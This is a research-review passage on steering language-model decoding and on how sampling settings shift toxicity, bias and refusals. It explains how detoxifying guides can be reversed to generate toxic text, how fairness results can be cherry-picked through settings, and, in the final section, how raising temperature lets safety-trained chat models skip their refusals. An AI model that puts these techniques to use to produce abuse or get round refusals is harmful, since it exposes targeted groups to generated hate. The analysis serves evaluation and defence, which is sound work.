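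Truncation therefore limits harmful steering only where the base model already gives the harmful words low probability. In the example of the quarrel over the fence, "rude" was the most likely word, so top-2 keeps it and a negative α can raise its probability further. Truncation also limits detoxification, because the decoder can't promote a polite word when every surviving candidate is an insult. And an operator who wants toxic text can leave out the truncation step.

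### Steering sentiment both ways

Liu, Sap and colleagues ran their two-way test on sentiment. The base model was the large version of GPT-2, and the guides were two models, one fine-tuned on positive film reviews and the other on negative ones. They changed only the sign of the steering strength to reverse direction.

They first sampled 25 continuations for each of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. From these openings they picked 5,000 neutral prompts (12 or 13 positive continuations each), 2,500 negative prompts (all 25 negative) and 2,500 positive prompts (at least 24 positive). A classifier then scored the steered text.

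| Prompts | Positive continuations, unsteered | Steered towards positive | Steered towards negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 94% | 4% |
| Negative | 0% | 36% | not tested |
| Positive | 99% | not tested | 36% |

On neutral prompts, steering controlled sentiment almost completely in both directions. It was weaker when the target sentiment opposed the prompt's, making 64% of continuations negative after positive prompts but only 36% positive after negative ones.

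The researchers suggest that it is easier to turn a positive opening negative than the reverse, although a reader may find the resulting sentence odd. Two other things probably contributed. GPT-2 itself leaned negative, since more of the 100,000 prompts led mostly to negative continuations than to positive ones. The selection was also slightly looser for positive prompts, which could include one negative continuation in 25, but this difference is too small to explain a gap of 28 points. The base model's lean is a more plausible explanation, and it would also affect neutral prompts. It shows up faintly there, as steering towards positive text multiplied the odds of a positive continuation by about 17, while steering towards negative text divided them by about 26.

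Steering reduced fluency about equally in both directions. Perplexity, the usual measure, is higher when a larger model gives the text a lower probability. It rose from 29 for unsteered GPT-2 to 46 in either direction. Sentiment and perplexity changed smoothly with α, so an operator could choose almost any strength from mild to extreme.

The guides could be smaller than the base model. With 124-million-parameter guides, the 774-million-parameter base produced 95% positive continuations when steered toward positive sentiment and 4% when steered toward negative, nearly the same as with guides of its own size. However, both the positive and the negative guide mattered. With only a negative guide to steer away from, 61% of continuations of neutral prompts were positive, compared with 94% with both guides.

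The scoring classifier was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the guides, so the decoder may have favoured words that the classifier happened to score highly. Human comparisons of samples from 90 prompts reduce that concern. Raters judged DExperts better than four of the five alternatives at steering positive prompts towards negativity, in 62% to 78% of comparisons.

Text can be negative without being toxic, as in "The film was dull." Liu, Sap and colleagues tested steering only away from toxicity, not towards it. DExperts cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries from 52% to about 13%.

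### Steering toxicity both ways

In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) also steered the large GPT-2, but they did so both towards and away from toxicity. The decoder first kept the k most likely tokens, then used a single small extra model of toxic text to choose among them. They tested both directions on two sets of 5,000 prompts, one of ordinary story ideas and the other of the most toxic openings in RealToxicityPrompts. The figures below are average Perspective scores multiplied by 100, not shares of toxic texts.

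| Prompts | k | Unsteered | Steered down | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story ideas | 10 | 21.6 | 14.0 | 24.0 |
| Story ideas | 20 | 20.6 | 13.4 | 25.7 |
| Story ideas | 40 | 20.9 | 14.0 | 27.7 |
| Toxic openings | 10 | 49.2 | 26.1 | 58.0 |
| Toxic openings | 20 | 48.0 | 23.7 | 58.8 |
| Toxic openings | 40 | 47.0 | 24.2 | 59.6 |

In these experiments, steering away from toxicity usually had a larger effect than steering towards it. On toxic openings with k = 10, steering away lowered the toxicity score by 23 points, while steering towards raised it by 9. This is partly because the decoder chooses only from the k most likely words. After a story idea, few of the top ten are toxic, so the decoder has few toxic words to promote. Raising k to 40 nearly tripled the upward effect on story ideas, from 2.4 points to 6.8, making it as large as the downward effect. On toxic openings, the gap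 narrowed but did not close, perhaps because plain sampling was already picking many of the toxic candidates.

The comparison with DExperts is less direct than the tables suggest. DExperts multiplies the base model's probabilities by a steering factor. At the setting Xu and colleagues chose, the formula instead uses the base model only to determine which tokens survive truncation. It then samples from those tokens in proportion to the toxic model's probability Q(v) when steering towards toxicity, and in proportion to 1/Q(v) when steering away.

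The unwanted model gives the three words probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, which the downward rule turns into 0.36, 0.36 and 0.27. The rule is meant to detoxify, but it raises "rude" from the base model's 0.10 to 0.27 because it ignores the base model's probabilities. Real toxic models presumably separate the candidates far more sharply than this toy one, and the measured scores did fall. But a rule of this kind favours any word to which the toxic model gives a low probability, including words that are merely odd.

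On toxic openings with k = 10, a measure of varied wording rose from 62 to 81 when Xu and colleagues steered the model away from toxicity and fell to 33 when they steered it towards toxicity. More variety may mean livelier writing or less coherent writing. The Perspective scores can't be used to tell which, and Xu and colleagues ran no human evaluation, to avoid exposing raters to highly toxic text.

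Steering also works on newer models, and the guide can be much simpler. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) used no extra model. They counted how often each token appears in labelled examples of a style and stored the results in a table. They then gave a fixed bonus to the tokens most typical of the target style, but only if the base model already ranked them among its likely candidates. They tested this on two Llama 3 models without chat or safety training.

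Their best evidence that the direction comes from the table is a test on reading level. With the correct table, GPT-4o judged 91.7% of the texts meant to be elementary to be so. With the table for advanced text instead, the figure was 9.5%. As with α, increasing the strength first raised accuracy on reading level, from 65% to 85%, and then lowered it as stronger steering damaged the text.

When the target was toxic text, instructions alone produced it 0.5% of the time, and steering with the table produced it 38% of the time. Steering therefore still failed most of the time. Much toxicity depends on context, which a fixed table doesn't include.

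### When a classifier does the guiding

A guide can also be a classifier that scores the text so far. *TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used one to create training data for toxicity detectors, which meant deliberately generating harmful text. These detectors often flag harmless sentences because they mention a minority group, and they miss hateful sentences that contain no slurs. To provide examples of both kinds of sentence, the researchers used GPT-3 to generate 274,186 statements about 13 groups, half toxic and half benign.

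Most of the collection came from ordinary top-k sampling, with example sentences as the prompt. About 5%, or 14,174 statements, came from beam search with an added term, so that each partial text's score combined its probability under GPT-3 with a classifier's toxicity rating. After toxic examples, the added term favored text that the classifier rated benign, and after benign examples, it favored text rated toxic.

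The data did improve detectors. The researchers retrained two detectors on equal amounts of guided and unguided text, then tested them on three collections of human-written text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one detector's scores on the three collections rose from 0.60 to 0.71, from 0.60 to 0.67 and from 0.47 to 0.66. The other detector improved by 0.05 to 0.09.

Guiding the decoder towards "benign" after a toxic prompt made its output less harmful. In a test on 125 prompts, human raters scored harm from 1 to 5, and guidance lowered the average after toxic prompts from 3.75 to 2.97. But across all the prompts, the classifier misjudged 26.4% of guided sentences, compared with 16.8% of unguided ones. A decoder that searches for text with a good score finds some text that is better and some that the classifier misjudges. Anyone who debiases a model by steering with a classifier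 and then reports that classifier's scores will therefore overstate the improvement.

DExperts has a related limitation, since its ratio can only reflect differences that the two guides have learned. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the detoxification test on GPT-2 and found that it still produced some politely worded stereotypes. They suspect that the model of unwanted text, trained on openly toxic comments, had too few examples of veiled toxicity.

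### Whom a decoder-level safeguard binds

Researchers who invent these methods acknowledge that the methods can be reversed. Liu, Sap and colleagues wrote that "any controllable detoxification method runs the risk of dual use" and named automatically generated hateful text as an example. Xu and colleagues and Hartvigsen and colleagues gave similar warnings. An and colleagues call their mechanism "directionally symmetric" and add that its simplicity makes misuse easier. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) extends the concern to methods that alter a model's internal signals instead of its output probabilities. *Emulated Disalignment* (2024) found that the difference between a safety-trained model and its base version can also be reversed.

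When a model's weights are open, a decoder-level safeguard binds only those who choose to run it, which could be used to argue that it is worthless. The safeguard is a calculation between the logits and the chosen word, so anyone who runs the model can set α to zero or delete the code. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards outside the model as trivial for such users to disable.

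The conclusion doesn't follow, because the person who runs the decoder is often not the person who might cause the harm. A customer of a hosted service cannot delete the host's code. Much toxic output is also unintended. GPT-2 often produced it after harmless prompts, and an operator who dislikes that has good reason to leave the safeguard on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that even among people with open weights, many lack the skill or motive to remove a safeguard, though it still considers determined abusers a concern.

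The argument also doesn't show that a safeguard would be safer outside the decoder. An open model's weights are as exposed as its decoder. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. Removing harmful material before training seems to have a lasting effect when it covers a whole scientific field, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Safeguards do differ in how hard they are to remove. Deleting a step in the decoder takes a minute, while retraining takes data, computing power and some expertise.

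Reversing a safeguard also takes more than removing it. Removal restores the base model's ordinary behaviour, which for GPT-2 was occasionally toxic, but reversal requires the guides. If a developer publishes a detoxifying decoder together with its model of toxic text, any user can steer the output towards toxicity by changing a sign in the formula. If the developer runs the decoder on its own servers and keeps the guides private, an outsider has to build something equivalent to get the reverse effect. An and colleagues' word counts suggest that a crude version would not be hard to build.

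*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes the same tension more generally. If a model is easy to steer, both careful and malicious operators can steer it. One remedy it discusses is for the provider to keep the weights private and offer access through an interface. As the last section described, several providers have gone further and stopped returning token probabilities. Liu, Sap and colleagues needed those probabilities to steer GPT-3 without access to its weights, and they used only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

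### What the model adds

Someone with full control of the decoder can produce any text, for example by ignoring the logits and printing a stored insult. An attacker can therefore make any model write abuse through its decoder, even a model that has never learned offensive words, so showing that this is possible doesn't help measure a model's danger. A better measure is how much the model improves on what the attacker could have done without it.

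Rearranging the formula makes this concrete. With α = −1, the new probability is proportional to

P(v) × P−(v) / P+(v) = P−(v) × (P(v) / P+(v))

Someone who has the model of unwanted text, P−, could sample from it alone. The base model and the other guide contribute the factor in brackets. Liu, Han and colleagues point out that their own method can be regrouped in the same way, as a small trained model that gains the benefits of a large one.

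In the sentiment experiments, Liu, Sap and colleagues also sampled from the guides alone, without the base model. After neutral prompts, 24% of the negative guide's continuations were positive, against 4% for the combination, and its perplexity was 65, against 46. The guide also tended to return to films whatever the subject. In that experiment, adding the base model made the text more fluent and relevant and the control more effective. After negative prompts, however, the positive guide alone produced positive text more often than the combination did (44% against 36%), though its prose was clumsier.

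The benefit of a larger base model also varies with the task. Liu, Han and colleagues steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 7-billion-parameter guides. The combination solved 32% of school maths problems, compared with 23% for the small chat-trained guide alone. On a Python programming test, the large base added 2 points, and a 13-billion-parameter base did slightly worse than the guide alone. Writing an insult requires little of the knowledge that a larger model adds. Writing a persuasive falsehood about a group, tailored to a local news story, might require more, but none of these experiments measured that.

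A fluent model may need little help from a guided decoder to produce text that passes for human writing. In a sample of 792 statements from ToxiGen, most raters thought 90.5% were written by humans. GPT-3 produced nearly all of the full collection from example sentences with ordinary sampling, so this result is due mainly to the model and the prompts, and very little to the guided decoder.

A language model also lets an abuser produce text in bulk. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) argues that language models can produce influence material quickly and cheaply with hardly any human effort, and finds small models well suited to covert use. This is more reason to worry about abusive text in bulk, but the need for speed and low cost counts against using reweighting to produce it, because DExperts has to run three models for every token. It took two to three and a half times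 as long as GPT-2 alone in the original tests, and about ten times as long in Surana and colleagues' replication. An abuser who already has a fluent model of toxic text and wants a million messages would save time and money by leaving out the other two models.

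## Experiments that vary sampling settings on models without safety training

Changing the temperature or truncation requires only editing a number in a settings file, whereas reweighting needs guide models or a table of word scores. Anyone who lets others change these settings should therefore know how much the change alone can affect the output. Three research groups measured this in 2022 on models trained only to continue text, not to decline requests, so refusals could not distort the results.

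Dhamala and colleagues had built the BOLD prompts a year earlier. *Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation* (Das and Balke, 2022) covered the most models, including three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. Xu and colleagues ran their sweeps to prepare for their two-way steering experiments. Two of the groups used GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3 from the research collective EleutherAI. CTRL is a 1.6-billion-parameter model from Salesforce.

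| | Dhamala and colleagues | Das and Balke | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 (small), GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-2 (large), GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B, GPT-3 Babbage, Curie and Davinci | GPT-2 (large), CTRL |
| Prompts | Templates about 11 groups, and BOLD openings about men and women | 40 templates about Black and white people | 5,000 story ideas and 5,000 toxic openings |
| Length of output | One sentence | 50 tokens | Up to 200 tokens |
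| Measure | Share of texts with negative regard or sentiment | Share of texts that are toxic or negative in sentiment | Average Perspective score |

### More variety, more negative text

Dhamala and colleagues varied p from 0.1 to 0.9, temperature from 0.4 to 0.9, and k from 10 to 2,000, changing one at a time. At each of the 25 settings, the models wrote 100 continuations of every prompt. The prompts included short templates, such as "The woman worked as", which Sheng, Chang and colleagues had written in 2019.

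With GPT-2 and top-k sampling, changing k alone could more than double the share of sentences with negative regard for a group. The share ranged from 16.5% to 36.8% for Asian people, from 17.4% to 36.3% for Christians and from 17.6% to 31.8% for straight people.

Settings that produced more varied text also produced more negative text. The researchers measured variety by the entropy of three-word sequences:

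H = −Σ r(g) × log r(g), with the sum running over every three-word sequence g

where r(g) is the share of all sequences that are g. H is high when a model uses many different sequences about equally often. Its correlation with the share of negative text was above 0.83 on the templates and above 0.90 on the BOLD prompts, for all three sampling methods and both measures.

Highly varied text is often incoherent, and classifiers trained on good English might misclassify it as hostile. Dhamala and colleagues checked this by scrambling 1,489 well-written sentences. When they swapped half of the words, the share with negative regard fell from 23.9% to 21.7%, so incoherence of this kind could not have caused the increase in negative regard and would have hidden some of it. They also counted words from a list of 4,783 negative terms, and the percentage of these words rose as p increased in both models.

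Gaps between groups, meanwhile, tended to narrow as the settings became more permissive. The rates of negative regard show why.

| Model and setting | Better-treated group | Worse-treated group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, raising temperature | Women: 15.6% to 28.1% | Men: 26.6% to 32.9% | 11.0 to 4.8 |
| GPT-Neo, raising p | Christians: 14.2% to 34.9% | Atheists: 37.6% to 45.5% | 23.4 to 10.6 |

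All four groups fared worse, and the gaps closed only because the better-treated group's rate rose faster. Publishing only the last column would make this look like progress.

Changing the sampling settings could also change which group was treated better. GPT-2's text treated Christians better until p reached about 0.65, and Muslims better above that. With GPT-Neo, the better-treated group switched between Black and white people near k = 250. The two groups' rates are almost equal near each switch, so chance could shift the exact point where it happens.

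Truncation can reverse which group a model describes more negatively. Suppose a model describes people from Ashby with one friendly word 60% of the time and with each of four unfriendly words 10% of the time. It describes people from Milton with a friendly word 65% of the time and with a single unfriendly word 35% of the time. Without truncation, 40% of Ashby's descriptions are unfriendly, compared with 35% of Milton's. At p = 0.7, truncation leaves only one of Ashby's unfriendly words, so its rate falls to 14%, while Milton's stays at 35%. The model's probabilities haven't changed. Ashby's rate falls because each of its unfriendly words is unlikely on its own, and something similar may explain why results worsened faster for the better-treated groups in the table.

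### Higher temperature, less toxicity

Das and Balke found almost the opposite. They used the same family of templates and generated 150 continuations per prompt at each setting. They varied the temperature from 0.2 to 0.9 while holding top-p or top-k fixed. For each model and group of prompts, they calculated the rank correlation between the temperature and the share of toxic text. The correlation is −1 if every increase in temperature lowers the share and +1 if every increase raises it.

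Their tables contain 84 such correlations for toxicity and 84 for negative sentiment, of which 79 and 80 are negative, respectively. Higher temperatures generally went with less toxic and less negative text. The trend was about as strong in large models as in small ones. It held for prompts about both groups, although text about Black people scored much worse throughout.

Some exceptions are large. On prompts about how people regard a Black person, with p fixed at 0.9, the correlation between temperature and toxicity was −0.92 for GPT-Neo 1.3B but +0.87 for GPT-3 Curie. Das and Balke attribute such cases to chance, even though Curie's result is statistically significant by their own test. Their significance figures are unreliable. One entry lists a correlation of −0.01 with a p-value of 0.03, which is impossible with eight temperatures. The direction of the trend is more reliable, because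 it recurs in many combinations of model and prompt.

The toxicity classifier is also a weak point, because 42% of the human comments it labelled toxic in tests were harmless. If those mistakes were more common in the repetitive text that low temperatures produce, they would exaggerate the trend.

Top-p had a similar but less consistent effect. At a temperature of 0.9, raising p usually reduced toxicity, and at 0.3 it had no clear effect. Top-k showed no clear relation to either measure. That may be because Das and Balke tried only six values of k, from 10 to 110, while Dhamala and colleagues went up to 2,000. With six points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the test could detect only a nearly perfect trend. The top-k test also covered only the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, because OpenAI's interface did not offer top-k.

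GPT-2 produced more toxic text using beam search with more than 20 beams than with any sampling setting in the study, though its sentiment scores did not show the same pattern. The toxicity result contradicted an earlier survey's conclusion that beam search was the less biased choice. Das and Balke suggest that searching for the most probable text brings out the offensive words that a model most strongly associates with a group.

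### Opposite effects on ordinary and toxic prompts

Xu and colleagues found both patterns in the same models. With ordinary story ideas as prompts, a lower temperature reduced toxicity. Raising p made little difference until it reached 0.9 for GPT-2 and 0.8 for CTRL, when toxicity rose. They concluded that after an ordinary prompt, toxic words are mostly among the least likely candidates, in roughly the last 10% of GPT-2's probability and the last 20% of CTRL's.

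They also report that toxicity rose with k. But GPT-2's unsteered scores, given earlier, fell slightly between k = 10 and k = 40, so any increase must have come at larger values of k.

The trends reversed on the toxic openings. Raising k from 10 to 40 lowered GPT-2's average score by about two points. More permissive settings let the model choose milder words instead of the abusive ones that the prompt had made likely. Beam search made the text considerably more toxic, especially with many beams, because it favours likely words at every step and an abusive phrase makes further abuse more likely.

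Xu and colleagues also suspect that GPT-2 amplifies the toxicity of its training text. That text had an average toxicity score of 13.3, while the model's stories averaged about 21. The researchers point out that the model spreads its probability more evenly than the training text does, which would make rare toxic words more likely to appear. This evidence is thin because stories may contain more quarrels than the web pages GPT-2 was trained on, and because their plot of word frequencies covers only the 200 most common tokens, which shows little about rare ones.

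### Likely words and unlikely words

The example of the new neighbour can reproduce the reversal, if "rude" and "helpful" trade places when the text opens with a quarrel.

| Temperature | "Rude" after an ordinary opening | "Rude" after a quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes "rude" more common in one column and less common in the other. The softmax formula gives the exact condition. Differentiating the logarithm of a word's probability with respect to 1/T gives

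rate of change of log P(v) = z(v) − Σ P(u) × z(u)

The sum is the average logit, weighted by the probabilities at the current temperature. Raising T lowers 1/T, which makes words with logits above that average less likely and words with logits below it more likely. In the example, the average at temperature 1 is about 1.40. A small increase in temperature therefore makes "rude" more likely after the ordinary opening, where its logit is 0, and less likely after the quarrel, where its logit is 1.79.

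As temperature rises, the probability of a word in the middle can rise and then fall. "Quiet" has a logit of 1.10, which is below the average at temperature 1, so its probability rises at first. But the average falls as the temperature rises, and once it drops below 1.10, "quiet" becomes less likely again. With a full vocabulary, a moderately likely insult could be most common at some intermediate temperature, and a test at only two temperatures could miss the peak.

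The formula is exact for a single word choice, but using it to reconcile the three studies is an inference, because none of them recorded how likely each offensive word was when the decoder picked it. The inference is strongest for the results of Xu and colleagues, who changed only the prompts and kept the models, measure and text length the same.

The choice of prompts is a weaker explanation for the disagreement between Dhamala and colleagues and Das and Balke. Both groups tested GPT-Neo 1.3B on the same kind of template and measured sentiment with VADER, yet they found opposite trends. Prompts may account for part of this, since one group averaged over 11 identities and the other covered only two. But the groups also differed in what they counted and how much text they scored.

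Dhamala and colleagues counted a text as negative if its VADER score was −0.25 or below, while Das and Balke required a negative score of at least 0.5. There may be many mildly negative words that are each unlikely, while the most strongly negative words may be among those a model is most likely to associate with a group. If so, raising the temperature would produce more mildly negative text and less strongly negative text, and both teams' results could be correct.

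Length could have the same effect. Low temperatures make older models repeat themselves, and a negative phrase repeated throughout 50 tokens can push a text over a strict cut-off. Dhamala and colleagues cut every output to one sentence, which would remove most repetition. Rescoring one set of outputs by both methods would test these explanations.

The groups also looked for settings that balanced clean text with good writing, and their recommendations differ. Das and Balke had 50 people rate samples for fluency and relevance. They then divided the average quality by the average of the toxicity and sentiment scores, and arrived at a p of 0.6 to 0.7. Xu and colleagues preferred 0.8 to 0.9 for creative writing. Dhamala and colleagues found that, with enough tuning, temperature, top-k and top-p could all reach about the same combination of quality, variety and negativity. An operator can't assume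 that a safe value from any of these papers will work for other prompts.

### Sweeps on newer models

Researchers can't easily repeat these experiments on the newest closed models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have restricted or disabled the sampling settings on many of them. Studies from 2025 and 2026 that vary these settings mostly cover open models and older closed ones, nearly all of which were trained to follow instructions. This makes the studies less comparable to the 2022 work than their subject suggests.

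The largest effects appear in computer code. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) had four models write programs that make decisions about people, such as who qualifies for financial aid. Automated tests checked whether the decisions depended on traits such as age, gender or religion. The models wrote five programs for each of 343 tasks at each temperature. The bias scores below are percentages.

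| Model | Temperature 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 60.3 | 60.6 |
| CodeLlama 70B | 65.2 | 62.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 38.6 | 41.2 | 42.7 | 44.4 | 36.7 |
| codechat-bison (Google) | 19.4 | 21.8 | 28.1 | 35.5 | 40.1 |

CodeLlama has its lowest bias score at temperature 1.0 and its second highest at 0.2. Google's model shows the opposite trend, and Claude 3 Haiku's score peaks at a temperature in between. A few of the reported scores are inconsistent. At 0.4, for example, the Google model's score for age bias alone is 27.0, which is higher than its overall score. An error of that size would not eliminate CodeLlama's 37-point swing, however. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* concludes that bias is a property of a model's weights rather than an artefact of sampling. The weights do appear to determine whether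 a model's score rises or falls with temperature, but a score that can more than double when the temperature changes depends on the decoder as well.

*How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in the same direction as CodeLlama's. The models wrote programs for hiring, college admission and medical priority, and the researchers looked for rules that add or subtract points for traits such as gender. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the share of biased programs from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.51 to 0.43. Code quality also fell, from 0.71 to 0.65, so the share may have fallen partly because the programs were worse. For Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers, the share of biased programs was between 0.62 and 0.64 at every temperature.

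Changing the temperature usually has less effect in tests that ask models questions. In *Contextual StereoSet* (2026), most models' results varied by less than 0.01 across temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1, though DeepSeek's varied by 0.031 and Grok's by 0.107. *FAIRGAMER* (2025), which tests models playing video-game characters, reports that raising DeepSeek-V3.2's temperature from 0 to 1 improved its fairness score by about 5% at most. *SESGO* (2025), a test of stereotypes in Spanish, found no temperature that was consistently better across models.

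Other sweeps also found that more random output is worse, as Dhamala and colleagues did. In *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Pandey and Chhetri (2026) gave seven models pairs of statements about Nepali society, one stereotyped and one contradicting the stereotype. The share of pairs in which the models agreed more with the stereotype rose from 0.36 at temperature 0 to 0.43 at temperature 1. Raising p from 0.3 to 1 had a similar effect. *Position* (2026) also found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced somewhat more stereotyped text under more random decoding.

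When Pandey and Chhetri had the models complete sentences, the share of stereotyped completions stayed between 0.740 and 0.755. That result is hard to trust. They say they counted a completion as stereotyped only if its similarity to a reference sentence exceeded 0.7, but the average similarity was about 0.22, so fewer than a third of the completions could have qualified.

The rule about likely and unlikely words fits much of these mixed results. If a model usually rejects a stereotype, more randomness makes it accept the stereotype more often, which would explain the rise from 0.36 towards 0.5. If a model's most likely program is biased, as may have been true of CodeLlama, more randomness produces more alternatives. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports that the link between GPT-OSS-20B's pronoun choices and cultural stereotypes weakened at a higher temperature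 in one condition, as would happen if the stereotyped pronoun had been more likely. These explanations are also inferences, because the sweeps measured outputs and not the ranks of individual words.

Low temperatures can also turn a slight preference into a consistent choice. *SPAGBias* (2026), which tests whether models associate places with men or women, found that temperature had little effect on most models but more on one from DeepSeek, and it attributes the larger effect to this amplification. Suppose a model gives "man" a probability of 0.51 and "woman" 0.49. Sampling at temperature 1 produces the two words nearly equally often. At temperature 0.1, the ratio of their probabilities grows from 1.04 to about 1.49, so "man" appears 60% of the time, and greedy decoding produces "man" every time. Many evaluators use greedy decoding because it gives repeatable answers, but here it would make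 a nearly balanced model appear completely biased.

Diffusion language models are a newer kind of model with new sampling settings. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, often more than one blank at a time. In *Beyond Model Weights*, Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on 10,000 questions about pairs of people. Half the questions gave too little information to choose between the two people. They kept temperature fixed and varied how many blanks the model filled per round, the order in which it filled them, and the size of the block it worked on.

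Across 24 combinations of settings, each model's bias score changed by more than 40%, and the models' ranking also changed. Operators adjust these settings mainly for speed, so a company that makes its service faster could unintentionally change the model's bias. Fast settings also made the models fail to answer in the required format more often, and the scores exclude those failures. This makes Dream-7B's scores at the fastest settings unreliable.

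Training the models to be less biased lowered the average score, but after one form of training, LLaDA still ranked anywhere from least to most biased of the three models, depending on the sampling settings. A debiasing result at one setting may therefore not hold at another.

The 2022 finding that has held up best is that a model's bias score depends on the decoder, sometimes enough to change how models rank. Whether a given change in decoder settings raises or lowers the score is no clearer than it was in 2022, and for many models the effect on short questions is small.

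### What someone can do with the settings alone

An attacker who can edit a default settings file can make a model's text worse without adding a guide model or changing any code. The effect is weaker than that of reweighting. Changing k roughly doubled GPT-2's rate of unfavourable sentences about some groups, whereas reweighting made the continuations of nearly all neutral openings negative. But a new value for k looks like ordinary tuning. The attacker would first have to measure which way the change shifts the model's output, and could not freely choose which groups to target, because the same change affects every subject.

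A well-meaning operator can cause harm in the same way by lowering the temperature as a precaution. This reduced toxicity on ordinary story ideas but increased it on toxic openings, so the precaution could fail with the users who worry the operator most.

A company can also pick the setting that makes its model look fair. With GPT-Neo, Dhamala and colleagues found nearly equal negative regard for men and women at p = 0.5. With GPT-2, the rates for Christians and Muslims were similar at p = 0.7 and 0.8. A company could test at one of those values, accurately report the small gap, and run its product at a different one.

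Searching through settings can flatter a model even when they have no effect. Suppose one group fares 4 points worse at every setting, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. A single measurement has a 2.3% chance of showing no gap or a reversed one. If the company makes 25 independent measurements, one for each setting that Dhamala and colleagues tried, the chance that at least one of them does so is

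1 − (1 − 0.023)^25 ≈ 0.44

Nobody needs to intend this. A team that tries several settings and keeps the best-looking result makes the same mistake.

Dhamala and colleagues listed the decoding settings behind ten earlier fairness papers and found that three stated none. The others used various values, often a p of 0.9 or 0.95, near the permissive end of the range, where the 2022 sweep found more negative text. The researchers therefore recommend testing several settings and documenting them, and warn against comparing debiasing methods across papers that used different settings.

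Das and Balke go further and ask evaluators to test the whole range of sampling settings. With GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.9, they found that top-k sampling produced less toxic text than top-p sampling with p = 0.6 when k was 50, but more toxic text when k was 70. A researcher who tested only one value of k could have concluded that either method was safer, depending on the value.

*Position* also argues for disclosure. It changed only how one model was tested and reached different conclusions about the model's fairness. It proposes a "Fairness Card" that records how an evaluator reached a result.

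Disclosure helps only if the figures include each group's own rate as well as the gap. The test also has to cover the setting the product uses and, if customers can change it, the range they can choose from. An evaluator who uses a language model as the judge also has to document the judge's decoder settings. In *When to Invoke* (2026), models rated the toxicity of texts that mentioned different groups, and the differences in ratings between groups mostly grew as the judge's temperature rose.

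*Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness audits for medical AI, measured how often a model's answers change when nothing about the patient has changed. Setting the temperature to 0 removed this variation for three of four models on the researchers' own machines and most of it for the fourth. The variation persisted on a hosted service, where rounding can depend on which other requests the computer is handling at the time. An auditor of a hosted model therefore has to repeat the same request many times and compare any gap between groups with the differences that appear when the group stays the same, to see how much of the gap is noise.

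## Experiments that vary sampling settings on models trained to refuse

The models in the 2022 experiments would continue any text. Chat models are further trained to refuse harmful requests, so they usually respond to a request for an insult with an apology. Changing the sampling settings can stop these models from refusing.

### Why a refusal can fail

Safety training changes the model's weights so that the words that begin a refusal become very likely after a harmful request, rather than adding a rule that blocks certain requests. Other openings keep some probability, and a decoder that samples can draw one of them.

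Suppose someone asks a chat model for a cruel rhyme about a neighbour. The model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.98 as the first word and "Roses" 0.02, a ratio of 49 to 1. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces that ratio to its square root, 7 to 1, so "Roses" comes up one time in eight.

| Setting | Chance of "Roses" in one answer | Chance of "Roses" at least once in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
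| Greedy | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Temperature 1 | 2% | 18% |
| Temperature 2 | 12.5% | 74% |

A higher temperature can make top-p include a word it would otherwise exclude, as with "rude" in the earlier example. With p at 0.95, the decoder never picks "Roses" at temperature 1 but can pick it at temperature 2. A truncation setting that protects a refusal at an ordinary temperature can therefore fail at a higher one.

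The first few words matter most because the model computes the probability of each new word from all the text so far, including the words it has already written. A response that starts with "Sorry, but I" will most likely continue with "can't", and one that starts with "Roses are red" will most likely continue with the rest of the rhyme.

Refusals also tend to start the same way. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) looked at 91 harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model from Alibaba, refused under greedy decoding. In 87 cases the answer began "I'm sorry, but I".

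The same researchers tested SafeDecoding, an older method that pulls the first two tokens towards the choices of a more cautious model and then samples as usual. On Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 2.0, changing those two tokens raised the share of harmful requests refused in one collection from 72% to 93%. In another collection, it turned most of the model's answers to harmless requests into refusals, cutting the share answered from 88% to 34%.

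Before a model generates any text, its internal activity indicates whether it is likely to refuse. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this activity at the last token of the prompt. In all seven models they studied, the classifier predicted almost perfectly whether greedy decoding would produce a refusal. Sampling picks the first word partly by chance, so it may not match that prediction.

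The rhyme example overstates the danger in one respect, because it includes only one way to refuse. Real models can refuse in many ways, and a higher temperature also makes the rarer refusals more likely. Howard and colleagues took harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B had refused under greedy decoding and sampled new answers. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 2.0 reduced the share of answers that began with a standard refusal phrase from 73% to 47%. The share of coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%, because most of the other answers still declined in less common words.

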